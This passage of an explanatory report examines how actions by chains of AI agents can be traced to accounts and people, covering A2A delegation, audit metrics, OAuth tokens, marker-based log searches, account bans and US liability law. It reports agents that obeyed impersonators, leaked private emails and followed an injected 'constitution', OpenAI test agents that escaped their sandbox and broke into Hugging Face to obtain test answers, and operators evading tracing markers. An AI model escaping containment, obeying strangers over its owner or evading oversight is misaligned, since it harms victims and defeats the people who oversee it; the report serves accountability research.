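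Operators write their own agents' cards. In a system that one developer describes on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, a coordinating model reads the cards to choose which agent to call, so a flattering description can get an agent chosen. An impostor could also publish a card in another company's name. Version 1.0 lets operators sign their cards, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists the signature as optional. A valid signature proves only who published the card, so a dishonest company can still sign a card that misdescribes its agent.

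### Whose model does the work

The travel agent uses its operator's model. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution", meaning that agents cooperate without sharing their plans or how their tools work. Tyk's *What is the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol?* points out that the caller doesn't need to know which model the other agent runs on. The travel company's model provider therefore charges the travel company, and Ana's side pays only for its own model to write the request and read the answer.

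When one agent calls another, the user's request runs on the server operator's account, which is the reverse of MCP sampling. Like the shop with a help window, the travel company is responsible to its model provider for what its callers do with the model. But its callers are programs, which can send requests continuously.

In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher told two agents owned by other people to answer each other's chat messages and add a follow-up question each time. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That many tokens is not expensive, but neither agent's owner had asked for the exchange.

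### What A2A leaves to implementers

A2A specifies how agents present a credential but not what the credential should allow. An older guide, Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, leaves that decision to each agent's developer. The current draft of the specification, as quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), also does not define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

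The draft does provide a way to reach the user. If the travel agent pauses its task to ask for permission, the assistant can pause its own task too, and so on up the chain until the question reaches a person. Agents must not treat the pause itself as permission, or assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages. These limits are sensible, but they still depend on a developer deciding that a purchase is important enough to pause for.

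Record-keeping is also up to the developer. Diagrid's *Making Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Communication Secure and Reliable with Dapr* notes that the specification advises companies to follow their usual practice on tracing and monitoring but does not require either. The caller that authenticates may be a coordinating service, so the travel agent may receive the identity of the company that runs the assistant but no indication that Ana is involved.

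### Where the link to Ana breaks

The travel agent uses a skill to search for rooms. The skill is an add-on that another developer wrote and hosts on its own server. It calls a hotel-booking service, which reserves a non-refundable suite for €900.

Assume that all four companies keep honest logs, but that none of them passes on any identifier beyond what its own call requires.

| Party | What its log contains | What is missing |
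|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant | Ana's account and request, the message it sent, the task ID, the confirmation | What the travel agent did |
| Travel agent | The assistant company's credential, the task ID, the message, its call to the skill | Ana's account |
| Skill | The travel company's API key, the search, its call to the booking service | The task ID |
| Booking service | The skill developer's API key, the room, the price, Ana's name as the guest | Who asked the skill for the room |

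The records stop identifying Ana's account at the first call, but an investigator can recover it because the assistant and the travel agent both logged the same task ID. Searches sent to the skill are harder to trace, because the travel company sends hundreds an hour with one key and the skill's log doesn't link them to tasks. An investigator might be able to match them by time when there are few searches.

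Ana's name on the reservation doesn't close the gap, since anyone can book a room in someone else's name.

### Measuring the break

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures for this problem. Each action has a chain of responsible parties, from whoever carried it out back to the person who began it. An investigator follows the chain through the records and stops at the first gap.

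- Attribution completeness is the number of relevant actions whose whole chain the investigator can recover, divided by the number of relevant actions.
- Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties recovered per relevant action.

Ana's booking involves four relevant actions. With all four logs in hand, an investigator gets this far:

| Action | Full chain | Parties in the chain | Parties recovered |
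|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the task | Assistant, Ana | 2 | 2 |
| The travel agent calls the skill | Travel agent, assistant, Ana | 3 | 3 |
| The skill calls the booking service | Skill, travel agent, assistant, Ana | 4 | 2 |
| The service reserves the suite | Service, skill, travel agent, assistant, Ana | 5 | 2 |

Completeness is 2/4, or 50%. Average depth is (2 + 3 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25, out of a possible 3.5. The 50% makes the tracing look better than it is, because the actions the investigator can't trace to Ana include the reservation, which is the one that cost her money.

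If every company had passed on the task ID and logged it, completeness would be 100% and depth 3.5. If the assistant's company then deleted its log, the investigator would recover one, two, three and four parties for the four actions. Depth would be 2.5, which is higher than in the original case, but completeness would be zero because no chain would reach Ana. An investigator who wants to know whether actions can be traced to a person therefore needs completeness, because depth only measures how many companies can be linked.

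Both measures depend on the logs being true. Nian and colleagues grade the reliability of logs separately. The lowest grade is for records that anyone can alter unnoticed, followed by append-only records, then records in which each entry is mathematically tied to the one before, and finally digitally signed records that an outsider can verify. If a company signs its log after a dispute has begun, the signature doesn't show whether the company changed the log earlier.

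Good logging need not be slow. Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers, checks and signs a record of each action before an agent carries it out, and it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But its records capture the immediate actor and the session, not the full chain behind them. To record the full chain, each company has to accept an identifier from the previous one and pass it to the next, which no company can arrange alone.

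Another of the team's methods, which works without logs, hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the matching keys can then tell which agent wrote which part of a joint text. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in groups of four to six agents. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods tested. The method could show that the travel agent wrote a sentence, but not who had asked for it.

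### Credentials that name the user and the agent

A simple API key tells the booking service that the skill's developer is calling. It does not say on whose behalf. OAuth token exchange, set out in 2020 in the internet standard RFC 8693, allows a credential to say both. An agent sends an authorisation server one token that represents the user and another that represents itself, and receives a new token that names the two together. If each party in Ana's chain did this, the skill might present a token with these contents:

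```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "booking-service",
  "scope": "rooms:reserve",
  "act": {
    "sub": "rate-skill",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travel-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The top `sub` identifies the user, Ana, and the outermost `act` identifies the current actor, the skill. The inner `act` entries name earlier actors. Under the standard these are for information only, so the booking service should decide whether to allow the call based on Ana and the skill. The inner names are the most useful part for an investigator, because with them the booking service's own log would show the whole chain. However, they are optional, and the companies would need authorisation servers that trust one another.

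*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal by Tobin South and colleagues, adapts OAuth to agents. It uses one token to identify the user, another to describe the agent, and a third to record that the user delegated a task to that agent. Nian and colleagues credit the proposal with signed tokens and rules that a machine can check, but object that it covers only the moment of authorisation, not what the agent does next.

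*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that no central body could issue every agent an identity, because people can copy or delete agents in moments, on platforms that share no common registry. In the paper's design, an issuer signs a digital statement about an agent, called a verifiable credential. The agent holds the credential, and anyone it deals with can check the signature. The agent's identifier comes from a cryptographic key, so the agent can prove the identifier is its own without asking a registrar.

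The design adds a fingerprint of the agent's model, a check that its behaviour still fits that model, and a time-limited delegation that ties its actions to a human. It would also commit collateral in advance, which is the most useful feature to an injured person, who needs compensation as well as a name. But the credential identifies the human through existing logins, so an intruder who has taken over Ana's login could presumably delegate in her name.

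All three designs prove who had permission, but not who caused the outcome. Suppose the skill read a hotel's web page on which someone had hidden an instruction to choose the suite. Every token would be genuine, and together they would show an unbroken line of authority from Ana to the reservation, but they wouldn't identify whoever hid the instruction. A fuller record of permission could then make Ana look more responsible than she was.

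Credentials can still prevent harm. The token above allows the skill to reserve rooms at any price. If it had set a limit of €150, the booking service could have refused the suite. The law on electronic agents governs whether Ana has to pay for a suite that her agent's agents ordered.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity and authorisation among its priorities. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper dated 5 February, consists mostly of questions, including what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

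According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would build on existing standards such as OAuth. It would look at logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the human who delegated the authority. Those logs would help with Ana's booking only if they spanned companies, and the concept paper is mainly about agents inside an enterprise.

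The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a 10 November conference session on NIST's next steps. NIST still labels the paper a draft, and the initiative appears to have produced no finished identity standard by early December 2026.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

A credential does not help if an agent takes orders without checking it. In the February 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, the agents mostly had to judge for themselves who was speaking. All six ran on OpenClaw, four with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. They chatted on Discord, controlled their own virtual computers, and could rewrite their own instruction files.

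The agents did most of what other people asked, unless it looked harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with the request. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email containing it.

A researcher impersonated Ash's owner by copying the owner's Discord display name. In the channel they had been using, Ash detected that the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name and followed orders to delete its memory files and give the researcher administrative access, even though the user ID was available there too.

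The case closest to a delegation chain began when a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to adopt a "constitution", kept in an online file that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules. Ash followed them, tried to get other agents to shut down, and removed people from the Discord server. It also sent another agent the link to the file without being asked. An investigator who looked only at that second agent would have found a message from Ash, a trusted agent, and would have had to go back two more steps to find the researcher.

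Agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored messages, and they spotted instructions hidden in code and an image. Agents can also pass each other warnings as well as bad instructions. One agent, Doug, warned another, Mira, that a researcher was making the same suspicious request of both, and they agreed to be more careful.

Shapira and colleagues describe an agent, Ash, that wrecked its owner's email setup at a stranger's request. They ask who is at fault and leave the question open. The stranger seems most clearly at fault, having knowingly pushed for it. The owner's share of the blame depends on how much access they gave the agent. The agents in the study had far more access than they needed to answer email, which was reasonable in a laboratory but would be careless in a business.

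### Agents that left the checking to others

A team of agents can also cause harm when every agent is cooperative and nobody is attacking. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams met business goals better but behaved less safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

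In the researchers' main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

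With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. More capable models do not always do worse in teams, though. When the task was to recommend news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

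The researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. Each coder tended to work only on its own part. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, and differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of it. For the news task, these behaviours explained the gap consistently only with Opus 4.7, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the full explanation.

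Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The best results came from making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's files, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone before work began.

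The study covers only Claude models, and one operator controlled each team and could appoint a lead. Nobody has the same power over all of Ana's assistant, the travel agent, the skill and the booking service, which belong to four companies. The travel company comes closest, because it received Ana's price limit, chose the skill, and could have required the skill to report the price before booking anything.

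## Tracing misuse to an account and then to its cause

The four companies behind Ana's hotel booking knew whom they had dealt with directly. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent usually knows less, and may have only a message or some odd network traffic. An investigator has to trace that evidence to an account at a model provider, then work out who caused the output. Researchers have a promising method for finding the account, but identifying the cause still depends on records that companies may not keep.

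### What each side can see

The victim sees only the act and the provider sees only the account, as with Ben and Ana's provider. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap.

Better logs aren't enough, because the provider also needs to know what to search for. If someone complains that an agent attacked a server on Saturday, the provider can't tell from that alone which of the day's sessions was responsible. Investigators can sometimes link an incident to the provider's logs through payments, network records and court orders, as Microsoft did with Storm-2139. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual cases, but object that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

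### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows that a victim can learn a lot about an attack without learning who was responsible. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, including how the intruder entered, through a malicious dataset, and which credentials it reached. But it still did not know which model the agents ran on, or even whether a provider hosted that model or the attacker ran it privately.

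The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. Although OpenAI did not intend it, the agents escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

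OpenAI held the other half of the evidence but took a week to recognise it:

- **11–13 July:** The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face.
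- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When it got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also come across the same outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

OpenAI (2026) made the connection public the next day. The two companies had detected the agents separately and linked their findings only by comparing details that neither could have interpreted alone. This case was unusually easy because both companies had security teams and wanted to cooperate, and because OpenAI ran both the models and the test, so there was no customer to identify.

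Even so, the agents used bystanders' systems and accounts. They launched much of the attack from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login. An investigator who followed the traffic back from Hugging Face would presumably have reached that customer first. The agents also used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online, so some of the activity would have appeared under the names of the users they belonged to.

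Hugging Face later recovered some of the agents' logs from the borrowed machine and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

### Giving the provider something to search for

Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two sides more directly by having the agent read something distinctive and then asking the provider to look for it. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, makes the request on the victim's behalf. The method has four steps.

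1. **Place the markers.** The authority picks markers at random, keeps its choice secret, and puts them in content that the agent will read. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise the authority leaves the content where it expects the agent to go next, such as in a file on a server the agent is searching.
2. **Record the time.** The authority notes when the agent read the content, from the time of the message or from a trap that signals when the file opens. It then allows some time on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
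3. **Search the logs.** The authority sends the markers and the time window to each participating provider, which checks the prompts in every session active during that window.
4. **Return candidates.** The provider ranks the sessions that match and identifies their accounts. It can act on the list itself or pass it to the authority for further investigation.

Suppose the email to Ben came from an agent that also handles replies. Police could reply from Ben's address at 2:05 p.m., include an invented invoice number, and ask providers to search for that number in prompts from 2:00 to 2:10. This fails if a person reads the replies, because the number never reaches a model. It also fails if the agent has already stopped or runs on the fraudster's own hardware. Even then, a provider could search its model outputs for the wording of the original email, if it had kept them and the fraudster had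 not rewritten the text.

### Two kinds of marker

A lexical marker is a distinctive string of text, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, that the provider finds with an ordinary text search. When nobody tried to evade the search, the researchers recovered every code they had put in a conversation and every random identifier they had put in a server's response.

However, lexical markers can fail, because a voice agent may mishear a code and a browsing agent may summarise a page before its main model reads it. When the researchers used a model to extract the content of web pages, the visible markers they report on still got through in more than 60% of cases, but not all.

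A semantic marker is a property of the content's meaning, style or structure, such as an angry tone or the layout of a page. It can survive rewording, and the provider detects it with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise such properties. One marker isn't enough to identify anyone, because many callers are angry, for example. The authority therefore plants several markers, *k* in total, and the provider reports a session when it finds at least *m* of them.

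In the researchers' conversation tests, the authority chose from a list of 30 writing patterns. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of them. If each pattern appeared independently in a tenth of ordinary conversations, about 0.9% of those conversations would contain at least three of any particular five. Real patterns tend to occur together, so the researchers had to measure the error rate.

### How well the markers worked

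The researchers tested semantic markers in three settings. The first was synthetic conversations between a person and an assistant. The second was web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The third was hacking tests, in which an agent tried to solve 15 security puzzles built for the study. The table gives results with five markers planted in each session. The "list" is the full set of properties from which the authority chooses five, and the operator never knows which five.

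| Setting | Markers required | Found, no evasion | Found, operator evades without knowing the list | Found, operator evades knowing the list | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The true positive rate is the share of marked sessions that are found, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked sessions matched by mistake. A stricter rule lowers both. Requiring all five markers on web pages cut the false positive rate from 10.6% to 2.0%, but also cut the true positive rate from 96.9% to 86.3%.

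Evasion can harm the agent's own work, because the markers are part of the information it needs. With nine markers in each conversation, evasion by an operator who knew the list reduced detection from 100% to 84.7%, but it also made messages 2.1 times as long and removed 28% of names and 27% of numbers. In the hacking tests, the same kind of evasion cut the share of puzzles solved from 39% to 17% with six markers, and from 31% to 9% with seven. The agent solved 46% without markers, so the markers themselves may have made the puzzles harder.

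These losses come from different settings than the detection rates in the table, so the study doesn't show what an operator would lose by reducing detection in conversations to 19.2%, the method's weakest result. Real conversations may also differ from synthetic ones, and the hacking error rate rests on only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made their markers easier to detect.

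### One guilty session among 10,000

Even a false positive rate of 1.5% produces many false matches when the provider searches the conversations of everyone who was using the model at the time. Suppose 10,000 conversations were active in the search window and one belonged to the harmful agent. The provider has a 96.4% chance of finding that one, but it will also match about 1.5% of the other 9,999, or 150 unrelated conversations. The chance that any particular match belongs to the harmful agent is 0.964 / (0.964 + 150), or about 0.6%.

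The authority could plant nine markers and require six of them to match. In the researchers' tests, that rule found 79.0% of marked conversations and matched 0.20% of unmarked ones. The authority could also plant a second set of markers and keep only the sessions that match in both searches. The table shows the effect if the errors in the two searches are independent.

| Rule | Chance of finding the guilty session | Innocent sessions matched | Chance that a given match is guilty |
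|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 150 | 0.6% |
| 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 20 | 3.8% |
| 3 of 5, two separate sets | 92.9% | 2 | 29% |
| 6 of 9, two separate sets | 62.4% | 0.04 | 94% |

The second set helps a great deal only if the errors are independent. But someone whose ordinary writing resembles the first set may well resemble the second too. Planting the second set on another day would help, since an innocent account would also have to be active in both windows. A random code would help even more, because it is extremely unlikely to appear in an innocent session by chance.

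A narrower window reduces innocent matches in proportion, so 1,000 active conversations would produce about 15. Reviewers can also use the ranking to start with the sessions that contain the most markers.

However, none of the sessions on the list may belong to the agent. The authority sends its request to several providers, and the agent may be using only one of them, or none. A provider that has never hosted the agent would still find about 150 matches in every 10,000 conversations. Chocron and colleagues recommend that someone review matches before anyone acts on them, and that the threshold reflect the consequences of a mistake. An investigation may reasonably start from a list of 150 accounts, but the list would be a very poor reason to suspend them all.

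### From the account to the cause

Even a perfect search would lead the police to Ana, who didn't write the prompt. Several other records could take the search further.

| Record | Who might keep it | What it could add | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| App identifier | The provider | That the call used the note-taking app's permission | It doesn't show who was controlling the app's server |
| End-user identifier | The business that called the model, with a coded copy at the provider | Which of the business's users the request was for | The business supplies it and may get it wrong |
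| Client log | The AI program on Ana's laptop | Which server sent a sampling request | The program may not have kept one |
| Record of sources | The client or app that put the prompt together | Which page, file or message each passage came from | It shows where the text was, not who wrote it |

An end-user identifier, such as OpenAI's safety identifier, shows which of a business's users a call is for. Anthropic has a similar optional field and asks businesses not to put a name, email address or phone number in it. The provider can therefore see, for example, that one user sent 40 suspicious requests, but it must ask the business who that user is.

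These identifiers have limits. A visitor who hasn't logged in may have only a temporary session number. OpenAI's identifiers don't carry over between its interfaces, so a business that offers both text and voice has to send the same identifier separately for each. An identifier is also only as reliable as the business's server. An intruder who controls the server of Ana's note-taking app could attach her identifier to a prompt she never sent, if the app uses its own API key.

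A record of sources matters most for prompt injection. The provider's log may contain the whole injected instruction without showing how it got into the prompt. The program that fetched the text could record where and when it got the text, along with a digital fingerprint of each passage. An investigator could trace the instruction to a hotel's website, for example, and ask the site's owner who had edited the page. Public archives served as the record in the Cline attack, but most prompts draw on material that no archive has copied.

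The parties also need a way to match their records. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes alerts about agents that may be misinterpreting their instructions. Each alert carries a request identifier and a response identifier, which the customer can use to find the corresponding work in its own logs. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete history, so the customer still has to keep its own records.

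### How providers monitor accounts

Most misuse never leads to a search like the one Chocron and colleagues propose. Providers run automated checks on the requests they receive and act against the account or user identifier linked to the misuse. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts GPT-5 requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level gets an error and a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

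When a business sends OpenAI safety identifiers for its users, OpenAI can act against a single user instead of the business. It may delay replies to that user while it runs more checks, or block the identifier if it is highly confident of a violation. It currently applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It relies on the business to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

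OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models with advanced hacking abilities. If a business does not use identifiers for its individual users, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. If it does, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. A small company that does not know about identifiers could therefore lose its AI features because of one customer.

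Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The totals don't show how many of those accounts were duplicates created for abuse, or how many had been used by someone other than the owner.

### Spreading and pooling

Monitoring by account works best when each person uses one account and each account has one user. An operator who spreads requests over many accounts can keep each one below the level that triggers action. For example, if a provider reviews any account that sends 20 suspicious requests in a week, an operator could avoid review by spreading 600 requests evenly over 100 accounts, so that each sends only six. Anthropic detected the copying of Claude through resellers by comparing accounts, but such comparisons can also link people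 who merely share an office network or a supplier.

Spreading also weakens the marker method. If an agent's calls are divided among several accounts, no single session may contain enough markers to match.

Pooling causes the opposite problem, because one account carries many people's requests. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to models from many providers. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, requests without a user identifier share a single identity for the whole customer account, so a provider that blocks one end user may block all of them. When a business does send an identifier, OpenRouter turns it into a coded value before passing it on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a similar service for calls to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

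Identifiers let a provider separate the users in a pool without learning their names. But to trace an identifier to a person, the provider may have to ask OpenRouter which customer it belongs to, and then ask that customer which person it represents. OpenRouter also lets businesses register their users and mark them as inactive, but this does not block a user's requests, so a business may assume it has stopped someone when it hasn't.

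### Suspending the wrong customer

A provider that suspends an account because its key was stolen stops the thief, but may also shut down the owner's business. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer suspects somebody misused one of their company's keys. The customer says OpenAI rejected an appeal without explaining what it had found. The post gives only one side and doesn't prove that anyone stole a key, but it shows how hard it is to answer an accusation without knowing which request caused it.

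Suspension can also cut customers off from evidence they need. In another unverified report, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer said in April 2026 that Anthropic had banned an entire organisation, including its administrators, who could then no longer see its usage or bills. Those records might have shown an unfamiliar key or a sudden increase in use.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says users can appeal a ban by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. People on individual plans who are banned for violating Anthropic's usage policy can still export their data. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may also ban a user's other accounts, so an innocent person could lose all their accounts because of a mistake about one.

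No AI Lockout, a campaign site that cites Anthropic's figures, reports 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, of which 1,700 (about 3.3%) succeeded. This rate doesn't show how many bans were correct, because there were only about 36 appeals for every 1,000 bans, and some innocent people probably didn't know how to appeal or couldn't show what had happened. Nor does it prove that the reviews were careless, since people who abused the service also have good reason to appeal.

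Mistaken blocks may be hard to reverse. OpenAI states that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier" under its general safety checks. The business could presumably give a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but it might also give one to a guilty user. OpenAI's *Safety* describes the record that OpenAI offers customers about a safety case. The record includes the identifier and whether the notice is a warning or a deactivation, but the reason field may be empty.

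Automated checks can also flag legitimate work as misuse. When Hugging Face tried to use hosted models to analyse an intrusion into its systems, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to run an openly published model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead. A provider that looked only at the prompts might have mistaken Hugging Face for the attacker.

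OpenAI is more careful in its alerts about agents. It tells the customer that an agent's actions need review, and it states that a flag does not establish that the user broke a policy. Providers could take the same approach to misuse in general. They could disable the suspicious key or app first, show the customer the times and sources of the requests, and close the account only if the evidence points to its holder. This would take more staff time and give a guilty customer longer to invent an excuse, but those drawbacks are acceptable when the provider has already stopped the suspicious use.

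### The privacy cost of more logging

Any record that could clear Ana also holds information about her. To show where a prompt came from, her AI program might have to keep copies of her notes, her calendar and the web pages she reads. A thief who got into the log would have all of it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, list overbroad logging among the risks of agents for this reason. They recommend that companies collect only what an investigation would need, limit who can see it, and delete it after a set time.

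Some compromises would preserve most of the value. A program could store the address and fingerprint of a passage instead of the passage. This would be enough to check whether a particular page had supplied an instruction, as long as somebody still had a copy of the page. A client could also keep its log on the user's computer, so that Ana could choose to disclose it if somebody accused her. But an intruder or a dishonest user could alter a local log more easily than a provider's, so it would be weaker evidence.

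The marker method also creates privacy risks. To find one session among 10,000, the provider's software has to examine the other 9,999, whose users nobody suspects. The provider runs the search internally, and the authority sees no unrelated conversations, but someone still has to review the false matches. A government could also use markers to find the person behind an agent that merely criticised it. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised parties with a legitimate basis, and have the provider record each one. These safeguards depend on the provider being willing and legally able to refuse a request.

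Deleting data has drawbacks too. The marker method needs stored prompts, so it could not search past prompts from OpenAI customers who have zero data retention. An innocent customer with this arrangement would also have less evidence to offer in an appeal. Businesses that handle medical or legal records may reasonably accept these drawbacks.

### People outside the account

These appeals and alerts are for account holders or the businesses that serve them. Ben is neither, so he gets no alert and can't log in to appeal. He also may not know which company to write to.

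Shi and DiFranzo looked for ways people like Ben could object. They examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Thirty clearly acknowledged that agents could affect people other than their users, and 37 clearly described some record of what an agent had done. Only two clearly explained how to undo or repair a harmful action, and only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and get a review. That one was a general paper on AI design, not a description of a working agent.

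The researchers chose documents that were detailed enough to study, so the sample isn't representative, and one person did most of the coding. Of the 63 documents, 28 showed partial signs of a way to object. Companies may also have complaint procedures that these documents don't mention, so the findings concern what an outsider could learn from public material, which is also where Ben would have to start.

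Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each important action its own identifier. An affected person could quote the identifier to the organisation responsible, learn on what authority the agent acted, and ask for a correction, without needing an account or access to the whole log. For example, a booking agent could put a reference number in every confirmation, and a traveller whose seat it cancelled by mistake could use that number to complain.

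This would work well for companies that want to be reachable. It would help Ben if the note-taking app had sent the email itself and attached a reference. But if the intruder copied the text and sent it from another address, Ben would have no reference to quote.

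## Liability in United States law

Under United States law, Ben's best claim is against the intruder, whom he may never find. Of the others, the app's maker is the most likely to owe him anything, but only if it was careless about its server. Ana probably doesn't owe him anything. Her provider probably doesn't either, although courts have decided very little about strangers' misuse of AI models.

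Most of the rules that matter to Ben are state law, so suppose that everyone involved is in California.

### What Ben would have to prove

The intruder lied to Ben to get his money, which is fraud. The app's maker, the provider and Ana did not lie, so Ben would have to sue them for negligence. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, negligence requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage.

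Ben has a further problem because he lost only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a huge gas leak sued for lost income, and the California Supreme Court ruled against them because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A person with a purely financial loss generally needs a special relationship with the defendant to recover it. Courts consider, among other things, whether the defendant's dealings were meant to affect that person and how closely the conduct was connected to the loss. Neither Ana's subscription nor the note-taking app had anything to do with Ben, so a court could dismiss his case without considering how careless the defendants were.

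Ben may still owe the builder $4,000. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer had paid a hacker writing from the seller's email account. A federal appeals court sent the dispute back to the trial court to examine whether each business had taken reasonable care. If the builder had left its email open to intruders, Ben might have a better argument against the builder than against anyone connected with the model.

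### Whether the email was Ana's act

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The act may be proved by any kind of evidence, including evidence that a security procedure worked.

The provider's log would be weak evidence against Ana, since a valid token shows only that she once connected the app. Section 9 requires a court to determine who acted, unlike the clause in her contract that makes her responsible for all activity under her account. The act also applies only to transactions, and Ana and Ben never had one.

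Section 14 matters more for the €900 hotel suite that a chain of agents booked in Ana's name. It allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If US law governed the booking, Ana couldn't avoid the contract merely because she never saw it.

That still leaves open whose contract it is. The official comments on the act compare an electronic agent to a tool, and the person who uses a tool is normally responsible for the results. Ana used the assistant, but the travel company used the skill that searched for rooms, and the skill's developer used the booking service, so more than one party could be responsible under this comparison.

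### Actual and apparent authority

The older law of agency, which covers people and companies that act for someone else (the principal), gives a clearer answer. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told it. Ana asked for a room under €150 and the assistant passed the limit on, so nobody had actual authority to spend €900.

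Apparent authority protects outsiders by binding a principal who led them to believe that an agent had permission. In California, carelessly allowing that belief is enough. The booking service saw Ana's name on the reservation, but the skill put it there. The skill also used its developer's API key, so the service has a better claim against the developer than against Ana. Her position would be weaker if she had told the service to accept whatever her assistant ordered.

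Courts would have to extend agency law to cover software. Under the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, a computer program cannot be a legal agent. A judge might apply the rules to the companies that run the programs, or treat the programs as tools and consider who was using them.

Ben can't rely on authority to hold Ana liable, because the email claimed to come from his builder and Ana never gave him any reason to think that the sender spoke for her.

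### Negligence when someone else commits the crime

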